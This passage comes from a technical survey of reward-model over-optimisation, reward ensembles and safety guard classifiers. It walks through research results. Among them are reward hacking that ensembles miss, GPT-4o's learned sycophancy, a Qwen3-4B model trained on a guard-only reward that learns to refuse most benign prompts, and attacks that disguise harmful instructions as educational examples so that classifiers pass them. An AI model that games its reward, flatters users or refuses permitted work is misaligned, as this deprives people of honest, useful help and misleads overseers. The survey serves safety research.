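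When the researchers trained the second network to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ was at most 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0. Larger networks predicted the representation more accurately but led to slightly worse selection, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well. The researchers expect the method to carry over to safety but didn't test it. If the generator often writes a certain kind of unsafe response, the second network would predict it well and the response would receive little penalty. An unusually good response could also lose points for being unusual.

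### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine $k$ scores. One is to take their mean. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest, $\min_i r_i$, and uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

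$$r_{\text{UW}} = \bar r - \gamma\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Suppose five models score one response 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.8, and a second response 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.5. Averaging picks the first response, with a mean of 1.6 against 1.4, because of a single extreme score. The worst-case scores are 0.9 for the first response and 1.3 for the second. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the uncertainty-weighted scores are 0.99 and 1.40, so both conservative rules pick the second response.

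Bradley–Terry training leaves a constant undetermined in each model's scores for a prompt, and this can distort worst-case scoring. If one model scores every candidate for a prompt 10 points lower than the other models do, the worst-case score always comes from that model. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt's candidates removes this offset.

Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In the main best-of-N test, the proxies had 44 million parameters and $N$ went up to 12,500. At the largest $N$, gold reward was about 30 percent higher with ensembles than with single proxies, and up to about 75 percent higher when 25 percent of the training labels were wrong. The single proxies had already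 over-optimised by then, so stopping them at their peak gold reward would have narrowed the gap. Gold reward never declined when ensembles used worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scoring, but it did decline with noisy labels when they averaged the proxies' scores.

In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough and had no noticeable effect on gold reward. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and this larger penalty considerably lowered its gold reward.

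These results probably overstate how well ensembles work because the test, like that of Gao and colleagues, could not detect errors in the gold model. If human annotators favour long answers, every model trained on their choices may overrate length. All five might then score a long, poor response between 3.6 and 3.8, and neither the lowest score nor the variance would reveal the mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent because their members shared the same errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking.

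Each extra reward model adds a scoring pass and more training. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on reward-model design, describes two kinds of ensemble from earlier work that need less compute. In the first, the members share one network but have separate output layers. The second adds a small set of trainable weights for each member. In a comparison the paper cites, the second kind protected better against reward hacking. This is plausible because members with more separate weights have more room to make different errors.

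### Stopping and relabelling during training

During reinforcement learning, developers can apply early stopping if they save copies of the generator at regular intervals. They sample each copy's responses to the same held-out prompts and have an independent judge rate them. If the ratings peak at step 1,000 while the reward keeps rising until step 3,000, they can keep the copy from step 1,000 without having to train again.

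The judge should be neither the reward model nor anything likely to share its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data. A second reward model can therefore reveal when a generator is exploiting errors specific to the first, but not when both have learned the same bias. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. Choosing among many saved copies of the generator also slightly optimises the judge's score, so the final comparison needs different prompts and preferably a different judge.

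Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model. To correct it, developers sample responses from the current generator, collect new comparisons from people or a trusted judge, and train the reward model on a mixture of old and new data before training the generator further. DeepSeekMath's iterative method follows this pattern. The new labels cover the unfamiliar responses that Gao and colleagues blamed for the decline in gold reward. High-scoring responses are especially useful to label, because the next updates would make them more common. The labels become outdated as the generator changes again, so developers have to repeat the process.

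### A robot with separate safety and task scores

Most of these experiments measured correctness or general quality. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured safety and task completion separately. Its generator uses camera images and a written instruction to propose short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. The system sampled up to 75 sequences at a time and predicted the result of each with a physics simulator. It gave each prediction a safety score from −1 to 0 and a task score from −1 to 1, added the two with equal weights, and carried out the sequence with the highest total.

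The experiment ran 60 test cases ten times each, using an accurate simulator and three with deliberate errors. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 percent of episodes safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3 percent. With the accurate simulator, best-of-75 selection raised safe completions to 49.8 percent and cut violations to 4.5 percent. With the faulty simulators, safe completions averaged 47.0 percent and violations 9.1 percent. Errors in the scores therefore eliminated most of the reduction in violations, although the robot still did slightly better than without selection.

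Performance on some tasks got worse as $N$ grew. In a group of difficult tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent between $N = 30$ and $N = 75$, while violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. The simulator used for these tasks exaggerated the arm's movements. The researchers chose this group after seeing the results, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

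A safety gate could not have caught all the unsafe movements. When the researchers discarded every sequence that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the one with the highest task score from the rest, the number of rule-breaking decisions rose from 95 at $N = 5$ to 161 at $N = 75$. More candidates gave the system more chances to find an unsafe sequence that the simulator predicted to be safe.

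Soft selection helped modestly. The table compares it with best-of-75. Each cell gives safe completion, then violations. The researchers divided the scores by their typical spread before applying $\lambda$.

| Simulator error | Highest score | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (λ = 16) |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (λ = 8) |
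| Noisy object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (λ = 2) |

With 600 episodes per setting, each completion rate is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is almost as large as the biggest improvement. The researchers also compared several values of $\lambda$ on the same cases they report, so the figures for the best ones are probably somewhat too high. No single value of $\lambda$ was best for both measures under every error.

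Reweighting the two scores had mixed results. The researchers fitted new weights for each type of error to maximise the average accurate score on saved decisions. With these weights and soft selection at $\lambda = 16$, violations fell from 5.4 to 4.4 percent for the arm that responded too strongly but rose from 3.2 to 5.1 percent for the one that responded too weakly. With noisy positions, the safety score was unreliable, so maximising the average set its weight to zero, although the need for safety had not changed. Safe completion rose by 2.2 points, but violations also rose, from 8.5 to 9.2 percent.

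### The measures compared

| Measure | What it needs | Cost | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the measured peak of best-of-N | Pool of responses with trusted labels | Labelling, repeated for each new generator | Declines beyond the pool size; rare harm |
| Audit and cap | The same labels, split in half | Little beyond the labelling | Poor ranking below the cap |
| Soft best-of-N | A tuned λ | Same draws as best-of-N | Sometimes returns low-scoring responses; overrated ones can still win |
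| Best-of-Poisson | A tuned average number of draws | Cost varies between requests | Same scoring errors as best-of-N |
| HedgeTune | Scores and true-reward labels for the same responses | One round of labelling | May settle on the wrong turning point |
| Limited weights (Huang and colleagues) | Scores on a fixed range and a tuned β | A second batch of draws | May reject good but rare responses |
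| Penalty for unfamiliar responses | Typical responses and access to the reward model's internals | A small extra network | Familiar errors |
| Ensemble | Several reward models, as different as possible | Training and running each one | Errors that all members share |
| Early stopping in training | Saved copies and an independent judge | Judging every copy | The judge's own errors |
| Fresh labels in training | New comparisons of the current generator's responses | Repeated labelling and retraining | New errors between rounds |

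## What one safety score leaves out and category labels supply

Khattar and colleagues added a robot's task score to its safety score and had the robot carry out the movement with the highest total. Chatbot developers often combine scores the same way. Even if both scores are accurate, the total can leave out information an operator needs, and category labels can supply some of it.

### Helpfulness can pay for harm

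Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilograms in a month. One reward model scores two responses for helpfulness and another scores them for safety, both from 0 to 10:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan for near-starvation | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Warning, with a slower plan | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Ranking by the sum selects the starvation diet, because it scores four points higher on helpfulness and only three points lower on safety. The total doesn't show this trade-off, since a response with 4 for helpfulness and 9 for safety would also get 13.

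Doubling the weight on safety puts the slower plan ahead, 19 to 17. But any weight determines how much extra helpfulness makes up for a loss of safety, and with this one, five points of helpfulness still outweigh two points of safety. If the scores are whole numbers, a weight of 11 rules out such trades, because one point of safety then counts for more than all ten points of helpfulness. However, that weight also lets a useless reply with a safety score of 8 beat an excellent one with a 7, by 88 to 87, which encourages over-refusal. A minimum safety score of 5 would reject the starvation diet and let helpfulness decide among the rest, provided that a 5 means the same thing on every prompt.

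A single reward model trained on overall preferences makes similar trade-offs, at a rate that depends on its annotators' choices and that nobody wrote down. *Llama 2* explains that Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict, which may make it hard for one model to do well on both.

Reward models can differ a great deal in how they rank different kinds of reply to harmful requests. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that QRM-Gemma and a Tulu model ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Of the refusal styles, reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest, even though users preferred it.

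### When every candidate is unsafe

Ranking returns a top candidate even when every candidate is unsafe. If 5 percent of a generator's responses to a prompt are safe, all 16 candidates are unsafe with probability $0.95^{16} = 0.44$. Best-of-16 then returns the least bad of them, and its top rank doesn't show that they were all unsafe. Getting the probability that all are unsafe below 1 percent takes 90 draws, and if the generator never writes a safe response to the prompt, more draws don't help.

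Rho and Lee (2025) report in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that the number of unacceptable responses selected by best-of-N more than doubled between $N = 1$ and $N = 32$. With a perfect ranking, the number would fall because each extra draw is another chance of an acceptable response, so scoring errors probably contributed. Their experiments concerned the sentiment of film reviews, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens with safety.

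A classifier can reject the whole pool, after which the system can refuse, try again or pass the conversation to a person. It needs to be very accurate to do this reliably. If it misses 5 percent of unsafe responses and its errors are independent, it rejects all 16 unsafe candidates only 44 percent of the time and lets at least one through the other 56 percent. Errors on similar responses tend to occur together, so the true failure rate could be lower than 56 percent, but 95 percent recall can still be inadequate for a pool of 16.

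A reward model could also reject the whole pool if its scores had a meaningful minimum. The classifier's advantage here comes from its fixed zero, not from naming categories.

### Which rule a response broke

Category names matter when different violations need different treatment. A reward model might give all four responses in this invented example a score of −2.4:

| Content of the response | Category | Possible action |
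|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to hurt themselves | Self-harm | Withhold it and offer crisis support |
| Includes a private person's home address | Personal information | Generate it again without the address |
| Reproduces a chapter of a recent novel | Copyright | Offer a summary |
| Explains how to attack a named person | Violence | Refuse and alert a human reviewer |

A single safety score would be enough to block unsafe responses, but not to decide what the system should do next. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool that sorts responses into a detailed set of categories to determine how best to respond.

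Labels on responses aren't enough for every such decision. A user in distress may receive a safe reply, so the response classifier has nothing to flag. To offer crisis support in that case, the system also has to classify what the user wrote.

A refusal label can distinguish a refusal from a useful answer when a safety label marks both as safe. The largest version of Qwen3Guard detected refusals with an F1 of 92.6 percent on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that can look alike, and 90.0 percent on WildGuardTest, a broader safety benchmark. An operator can use such labels to find topics that the model refuses too often.

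Category labels also make it easier to find a failure that an average hides. Suppose a test set has 1,000 unsafe responses, only 20 of which involve self-harm. A classifier that catches 5 of those 20 and 95 percent of the rest has an overall recall of 93.6 percent. Only a separate recall figure for self-harm would show that the classifier misses three quarters of those cases.

In *RewardBench* (2024), the older benchmark of reward models, one reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 86.7 percent on the safety section. It scored between 82.0 and 99.0 percent on four of the section's five parts, but 61.8 percent on the part taken from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. This breakdown came from labels on the test questions, so developers can check a reward model by category even though it outputs only a score.

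### Building a category classifier

Annotators need a written safety policy before they can label consistently. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a short one for classifying users' messages. It lists nine kinds of violation and distinguishes requesting or producing harmful content from merely mentioning a sensitive topic. For example, asking how to build a pipe bomb violates the policy, but asking about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history does not.

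A policy for responses needs its own definition of harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the harmful request and gives help that could work. Under this definition, "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" is harmless if nothing follows. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave such empty promises an average harmfulness score of 0.96 out of 1, even though its instructions explicitly said to treat them as safe.

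Labels on prompts can't replace labels on responses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The source datasets labelled 53 percent of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5 percent led any model to respond harmfully, and just 18 prompts led all seven to do so. Prompt and response labels agreed in 50.5 percent of cases. Part of the mismatch comes from definitions, since many of the "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not involve anything dangerous.

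#### Categories and severity

The policy next lists the categories, each with a definition and a rule for overlaps. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses eight categories for responses: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright. A ninth, for attempts to defeat a chatbot's safety rules, applies only to prompts. Instructions for hacking an ex-partner's phone to publish intimate pictures would fit at least three of these, so the policy has to allow several labels or specify which takes priority. Splitting a category makes sense when its parts need different actions.

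Severity is separate from category. Qwen3Guard has three "severity levels," but one of them, "controversial," means that people or applications may disagree about the content, not that it is moderately harmful. A scale of harm would need its own definitions, for example to distinguish a general remark about poisons from a usable recipe.

#### Hard examples

A classifier trained on obvious cases can learn to react to single words. The Qwen Team therefore generated pairs that look alike but need different labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. In harder pairs, the harmless prompt also contains the alarming word, as in "How to kill a mosquito" or a question about how to "kill" a frozen program.

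Unsafe responses are difficult to collect because chatbots with safety training rarely write them. The Qwen Team generated them with base models, which lack that training. Only 3.7 percent of the responses in Mishra and colleagues' corpus were harmful, too few for ordinary fine-tuning to work well. Mishra and colleagues tried several remedies, including repeating harmful examples until they made up 20 percent of the training data. Such rebalancing tends to raise the probabilities of harm that the classifier assigns, so developers should choose thresholds on data with a realistic share of harmful responses.

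#### Labels

Annotators often disagree about the responses that matter most, those that may be harmful. Two people labelled 1,050 responses for Mishra and colleagues and agreed on 92.6 percent, but most of that agreement was on plainly safe responses. One annotator marked 161 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both marked only 93 of the 171 responses that at least one of them considered harmful.

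The Qwen Team assigned safety levels by a vote among language models, and these labels had an F1 above 90 percent on a set labelled by people. The team also split the training data in half and used models trained on each half to correct labels in the other, which prevents a model from repeating the errors it learned.

#### A threshold for each category

A missed suicide method and a missed song lyric shouldn't cost the same. Let $p_k$ be the calibrated probability that a response violates category $k$, $M_k$ the cost of missing a violation and $F_k$ the cost of a false alarm. Letting the response through has an expected cost of $p_k M_k$, while rejecting it costs $(1-p_k)F_k$ on average. Considering that category alone, rejection is cheaper when

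$$p_k > \frac{F_k}{F_k + M_k}.$$

The probability threshold is 0.05 for self-harm if missing a violation is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.50 for copyright if the two errors are equally bad. Since guard models are often poorly calibrated, developers should also check each threshold's recall and false alarms on held-out examples.

False alarms accumulate across categories, so adding a category can raise the total false-alarm rate even if its own rate is low. For example, eight thresholds that each reject 1 percent of safe responses would together reject up to 8 percent, or 7.7 percent if their errors were independent.

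Published tests rarely set a separate threshold for each category. Mishra and colleagues, for example, tuned one threshold per classifier. Even without probabilities, an operator of Qwen3Guard could use its category labels to reject "controversial" responses about self-harm and allow those about politics.

#### Separate tests

The final test should report recall for each category and false alarms on the hard safe examples. Small categories need extra data. If a classifier catches 5 of 20 self-harm responses, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. Estimating a recall of about 90 percent to within 5 points takes roughly 140 unsafe examples for each category in each language.

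### Fixed labels, graded labels and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a fixed taxonomy. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Its output averaged 1.3 words in the tests in *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), so it takes little time to generate. Developers whose rules differ from Meta's generally need to fine-tune the model.

Qwen3Guard also has a fixed taxonomy, but it adds the "controversial" level and the refusal label. It comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Another version monitors a response as the generator produces it.

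With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy with each request. The model applies it to the content and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and use it the same day, without first collecting thousands of posts.

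That flexibility requires more time and computation. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology and self-harm, then has a larger reasoning model review that content. In some recent launches, such reasoning took up to 16 percent of all computation.

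Li and colleagues tested all three guard models on telling safe from unsafe and on naming the right category. The first two columns come from four datasets that the researchers also used to train their own guard model, GSPR, and the last two come from four other datasets. Each figure is the percentage correct.

| Model | Safe or unsafe | Category | Safe or unsafe, other data | Category, other data |
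|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 78.6 | 1.8 | 91.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 84.4 | 51.6 | 90.7 | 47.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 79.7 | 63.3 | 89.0 | 71.2 |
| GSPR (8B) | 86.4 | 77.9 | 93.1 | 79.9 |

The test supplied a different list of categories with each dataset, but Llama Guard 3 could only answer in its own format, so its category results don't measure how well it recognises harm. Qwen3Guard's fixed list of categories may have lowered its results too. That explanation doesn't apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, which is designed to follow a supplied policy. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, it correctly judged 96.5 percent of the prompts unsafe but chose the right category for only 51.0 percent.

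If a classifier confuses violence with illegal acts, the error may make no difference when the system blocks both. But if it labels a self-harm response as violence, the user may get a refusal when they needed crisis support. The case for category labels is therefore weakest where they should be most useful, because when the system's action depends on the category, a wrong label can lead to the wrong action.

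### Qwen3Guard's results on responses

A classifier used for best-of-N selection or training has to judge responses. The Qwen Team tested Qwen3Guard on six public sets of responses and one of its own, which contains reasoning models' answers and the reasoning behind them. The table gives F1 in percent for the 8-billion-parameter version and, for comparison, two older guard models. Only strict mode counts responses labeled "controversial" as unsafe.

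| Test | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 84.5 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 45.2 | 64.2 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | 67.9 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest | 89.8 | 94.7 | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 66.1 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 69.5 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Reasoning and answers | 72.0 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
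| Average | 70.7 | 79.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 |

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 83.9, slightly higher than either column, because it uses the score from the better mode on each test. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. On responses, the choice of mode makes little difference, and Qwen3Guard leads the older models in either mode.

Qwen3Guard's reported average on English prompts is 90.0 percent, ahead of PolyGuard, another guard model, at 87.0. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard would fall slightly behind PolyGuard, averaging 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode.

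The two modes differ more on prompts than on responses because the benchmarks' safety policies also differ more on prompts. The Qwen Team suggests that some benchmarks label a borderline prompt safe because they assume the chatbot will answer it safely, while others label it unsafe to keep it from reaching the chatbot. Labeling a response depends less on such assumptions because the chatbot's answer is there to read. SafeRLHF is an exception, with a gap of 6.3 points between the modes.

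### Where category classifiers fail

Each benchmark has its own safety policy, so a classifier can score low because it is inaccurate or only because it follows different rules. In a recent example from Mishra and colleagues, the released version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 25 percent on their responses, and fine-tuning it on their labels raised this to 81 percent. Precision rose from 17 to 75 percent and recall from 45 to 88 percent.

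The original model evidently had the capacity for the task but had learned a different definition of harm. Fine-tuning also greatly improved how well it ranked harmful responses above safe ones, so a better threshold alone wouldn't have been enough. WildGuard started much closer to the researchers' definition and improved only from 60 to 66 percent. The test doesn't show which definition is right. An AI judge, checked against human judgments on a sample, supplied all the training and test labels, so the classifiers may also have learned some of the judge's tendencies.

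The share of unsafe examples also affects F1. If a classifier catches 90 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly rejects 5 percent of safe ones, its F1 is 92 percent on a test where half the responses are unsafe. On a test where 3.6 percent are unsafe, as in Mishra and colleagues' test set, its F1 falls to 55 percent, although the classifier is unchanged. Most of the responses it rejects are now safe because the test contains far more safe responses than unsafe ones.

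Lack of data hurts performance on rare categories. In the Qwen Team's own test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard identified most categories well but did worse on copyright, which the team attributes to that category's rarity. A public benchmark may contain only a handful of copyright cases, so the weakness would barely affect an overall score.

A classifier can miss harms outside its taxonomy altogether. The Qwen Team built a Chinese dataset about politically sensitive topics, a category in its own policy. On the responses, Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 90.4 percent in strict mode, while Llama Guard 3 scored 28.0. Language alone doesn't explain the gap, since Llama Guard 3 scored 66.8 on Chinese translations of WildGuardTest responses. It apparently wasn't trained to flag most of this material, and many operators outside China wouldn't want it to. Supplying the policy at run time makes it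 easier to add a missing harm, but someone still has to identify it and write it into the policy.

Classifiers also miss some harmful responses that are presented in unusual ways. Yang and colleagues used attacks that persuade a chatbot to present harmful instructions as negative examples for education. Several classifiers often treated the responses as harmless. One Llama Guard model gave them an average harmfulness score of 0.08 out of 1, almost the same as for completely safe responses.

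#### Newer tests

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares Qwen3Guard with LLaDA-Guard and several older models. Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking unsafe examples above safe ones, but its F1 on prompts was lower than LLaDA-Guard's on the ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation benchmarks. This again suggests that choosing a cut-off is difficult.

The same tests measured over-refusal on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. WildGuard correctly accepted 77.0 percent, while Llama Guard 3 accepted 94.8 percent but did worse at separating safe from unsafe examples elsewhere. In another test with harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard wrongly flagged more of them when they contained more words typical of attacks. These results come from a paper that introduces LLaDA-Guard, so they aren't fully independent, and neither are those of Li and colleagues.

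Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has less at stake, although it ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested. It tested guard models on 7,232 prompts and reported recall separately from specificity, the share of safe prompts that a model accepts. It recommends favouring recall for uses such as child safety and specificity for uses such as creative writing tools. It didn't test any responses, so its ranking is a poor guide to choosing a classifier for best-of-N selection.

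### What a score can express

A classifier's probability estimates how likely a violation is, not how bad it would be. Suppose one response has a 95 percent chance of breaking a copyright rule and another has a 30 percent chance of containing usable suicide instructions. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 in every category rejects the first and accepts the second. If the operator rates the harms at 1 and 10, the expected harm is $0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$ for the first and $0.30 \times 10 = 3.0$ for the second, so a severity score correctly ranks the second as worse.

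Thresholds set by category can get the accept-or-reject decision right, but they don't rank the responses that fall on the same side. Ranking matters when a developer wants to know whether a generator's remaining failures are getting milder. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) finds that harm shifted from more severe to less severe after a new kind of safety training. A safe-or-unsafe label would not have shown any improvement among responses that stayed unsafe. In the same paper, human reviewers rated the safety of responses from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), with two borderline levels in between.

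A score can also reflect qualities that no category covers. Flattery, coldness and needless alarm can make a response worse without breaking a rule in Qwen3Guard's taxonomy. A reward model may learn to penalise them if its annotators do. It may also learn to reward them, as probably happened with flattery when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. Without a list of these qualities, nobody can be sure that the score reflects them.

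The lack of a fixed zero is a fault of training on pairs and can be repaired. Rho and Lee let annotators reject every response they are shown. If $R_i$ is the score of response $i$ and rejecting everything has a score of 0, the probability that an annotator picks response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_i = \ln\frac{P(i)}{P(\text{reject all})}.$$

If annotators pick one response half the time, another a quarter of the time and reject both in the remaining quarter, the two responses score 0.69 and 0. A positive score means that annotators would choose the response over no response, so a system can return no answer when every score is negative. On film reviews, a version of best-of-N that required a minimum score let through 70 percent fewer unacceptable responses.

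As with classifiers, the zero point depends on the mix of training data. If developers doubled the number of "reject all" choices relative to the others, every score would fall by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Annotators may also apply different standards to different prompts. Rho and Lee intend this, because factual questions require more precision than creative ones. When judging safety, annotators would need a written policy to keep their standard consistent.

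If annotators judge overall quality, helpfulness can still offset harm in the score, even with a fixed zero. Preventing this requires a score for safety alone, as in cost models or the configurable reward model of Jiang and colleagues. Such a score can express severity and be used to reject every candidate when all are unsafe. But it doesn't show which rule a response broke, and testing it by category still requires labelled examples.

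### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published comparison, or at least none that is easy to find, of the errors that preference-trained reward models and guard models make on the same labelled safety data. The closest results are about other questions.

*MM-Eval* (2024) tests reward models on prompts and unsafe responses from WildGuardTest, a benchmark also used to test guard models, but translates them into other languages and pairs each unsafe response with a newly written refusal. The reward model only has to rank the refusal above the unsafe response, whereas a guard model has to judge each response on its own, so the two accuracies can't be compared.

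Yang and colleagues tested graded judges and classifiers on the same responses, but included no preference-trained reward models. For full credit on a harmful prompt, a method had to score all four harmful responses above the harmless ones. It got partial credit if it only separated them from safe replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the best grading instructions scored 0.75 out of 1, and instructions asking for a two-way verdict scored 0.73. Two other sets of grading instructions scored only 0.51 and 0.56, so the wording of the instructions evidently mattered more than whether the output was a grade or a label. Four widely used guard models scored between 0.11 and 0.48, partly because they could lose all credit for a prompt by missing one of its four harmful responses.

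*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of guard models and reward models, but it compares them as sources of training rewards. Training on a guard model's score alone worked as well as training on a reward model's score alone, or better. That result doesn't show which model makes fewer mistakes on a fixed set of responses.

A fair test would be relatively easy to run. It would need several labelled responses to each prompt, both safe and unsafe, in every category. Comparing responses to the same prompt would measure ranking unaffected by the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores for each prompt. Giving each model one cut-off for all prompts, chosen so that both models reject the same share of safe responses, would then measure how much those constants matter.

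## Using category labels as training rewards

A developer who already has a guard model can use its verdicts as the reward to train the generator to write responses that the guard accepts. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes such an experiment. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its thinking first. They used GSPO, a method related to GRPO that also scores each response relative to the others in its group, and compared two rewards.

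The guard-only reward depends on nothing but the safety label. For a prompt $x$, thinking $t$ and final answer $y$,

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Qwen3Guard labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

"Controversial" counts as not safe. The hybrid reward also uses Qwen3Guard's refusal label and a helpfulness score $h(x,y)$ from WorldPM, a reward model:

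$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ h(x,y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ h(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An unsafe response can never earn more than −10, and a refusal can never earn more than −5. Any other response keeps its helpfulness score. These are the results when the generator answered directly, without thinking:

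| Measure | Original | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard v2 | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The team did not use Qwen3Guard for these safety ratings because the generator might have learned to exploit its errors. WildGuard also identified the refusals, and Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model, was a second judge. Results were similar with thinking switched on.

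The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, so a generator that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one would have a refusal rate of 90.5 percent. A generator with a refusal rate of 96.6 percent refused about 2,135 prompts, so it must have refused at least 135 of the benign ones, or 64 percent. The hybrid reward's 5.3 percent is about 117 refusals, so at least 1,883 harmful prompts got some other kind of reply, which could be a warning, a safe alternative or real help with something harmful. Separate refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts would have been more informative than one combined rate.

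The guard-only generator's scores on standard capability tests barely changed when it collapsed into refusals. Its score rose from 19.1 to 19.5 percent on AIME25, a mathematics competition, and from 41.7 to 42.0 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A developer who checked only such tests would have concluded that the safety training had not made the model less useful.

### Why refusing was the easiest way to earn the reward

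Under the guard-only reward, "I can't help with that" earns the maximum of 1 point. Suppose refusals of a harmful prompt pass the guard 99.9 percent of the time, while careful and useful replies pass 90 percent of the time because their subject sometimes looks suspicious. The average rewards are then 0.999 and 0.90. Since usefulness adds nothing to the reward, training makes refusals more likely.

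All the training prompts were harmful, so the generator was never trained on a prompt that it should simply have answered. Adding benign prompts would not have fixed the reward, because a refusal to explain how to boil an egg is also safe and would also earn 1 point.

The hybrid reward penalizes refusals heavily. If a refusal and a careful reply both have a helpfulness score of 1, the refusal receives −5 and the careful reply receives 1. Many developers would consider it acceptable to refuse a harmful prompt, but the penalty applied to those refusals too, which probably explains why refusals fell below their original level. The effect of the fixed limits also depends on WorldPM's scale. If every response to some prompt had a helpfulness score below −10, all three lines of the formula would return that score, so no response would be penalized.

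### When a whole group gets the same label

Pass-or-fail labels become less informative as training succeeds. Methods such as GRPO learn only from differences in reward within a group of responses. If each response in a group of eight passes with probability 0.99, all eight pass in about 92 percent of groups ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$). The generator learns nothing from those groups because every response earns the same reward.

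| Chance that a response passes | Groups of 8 with identical labels | Groups of 64 with identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

These figures assume that every prompt is equally difficult. If the failures cluster on a few difficult prompts, even more groups have identical labels.

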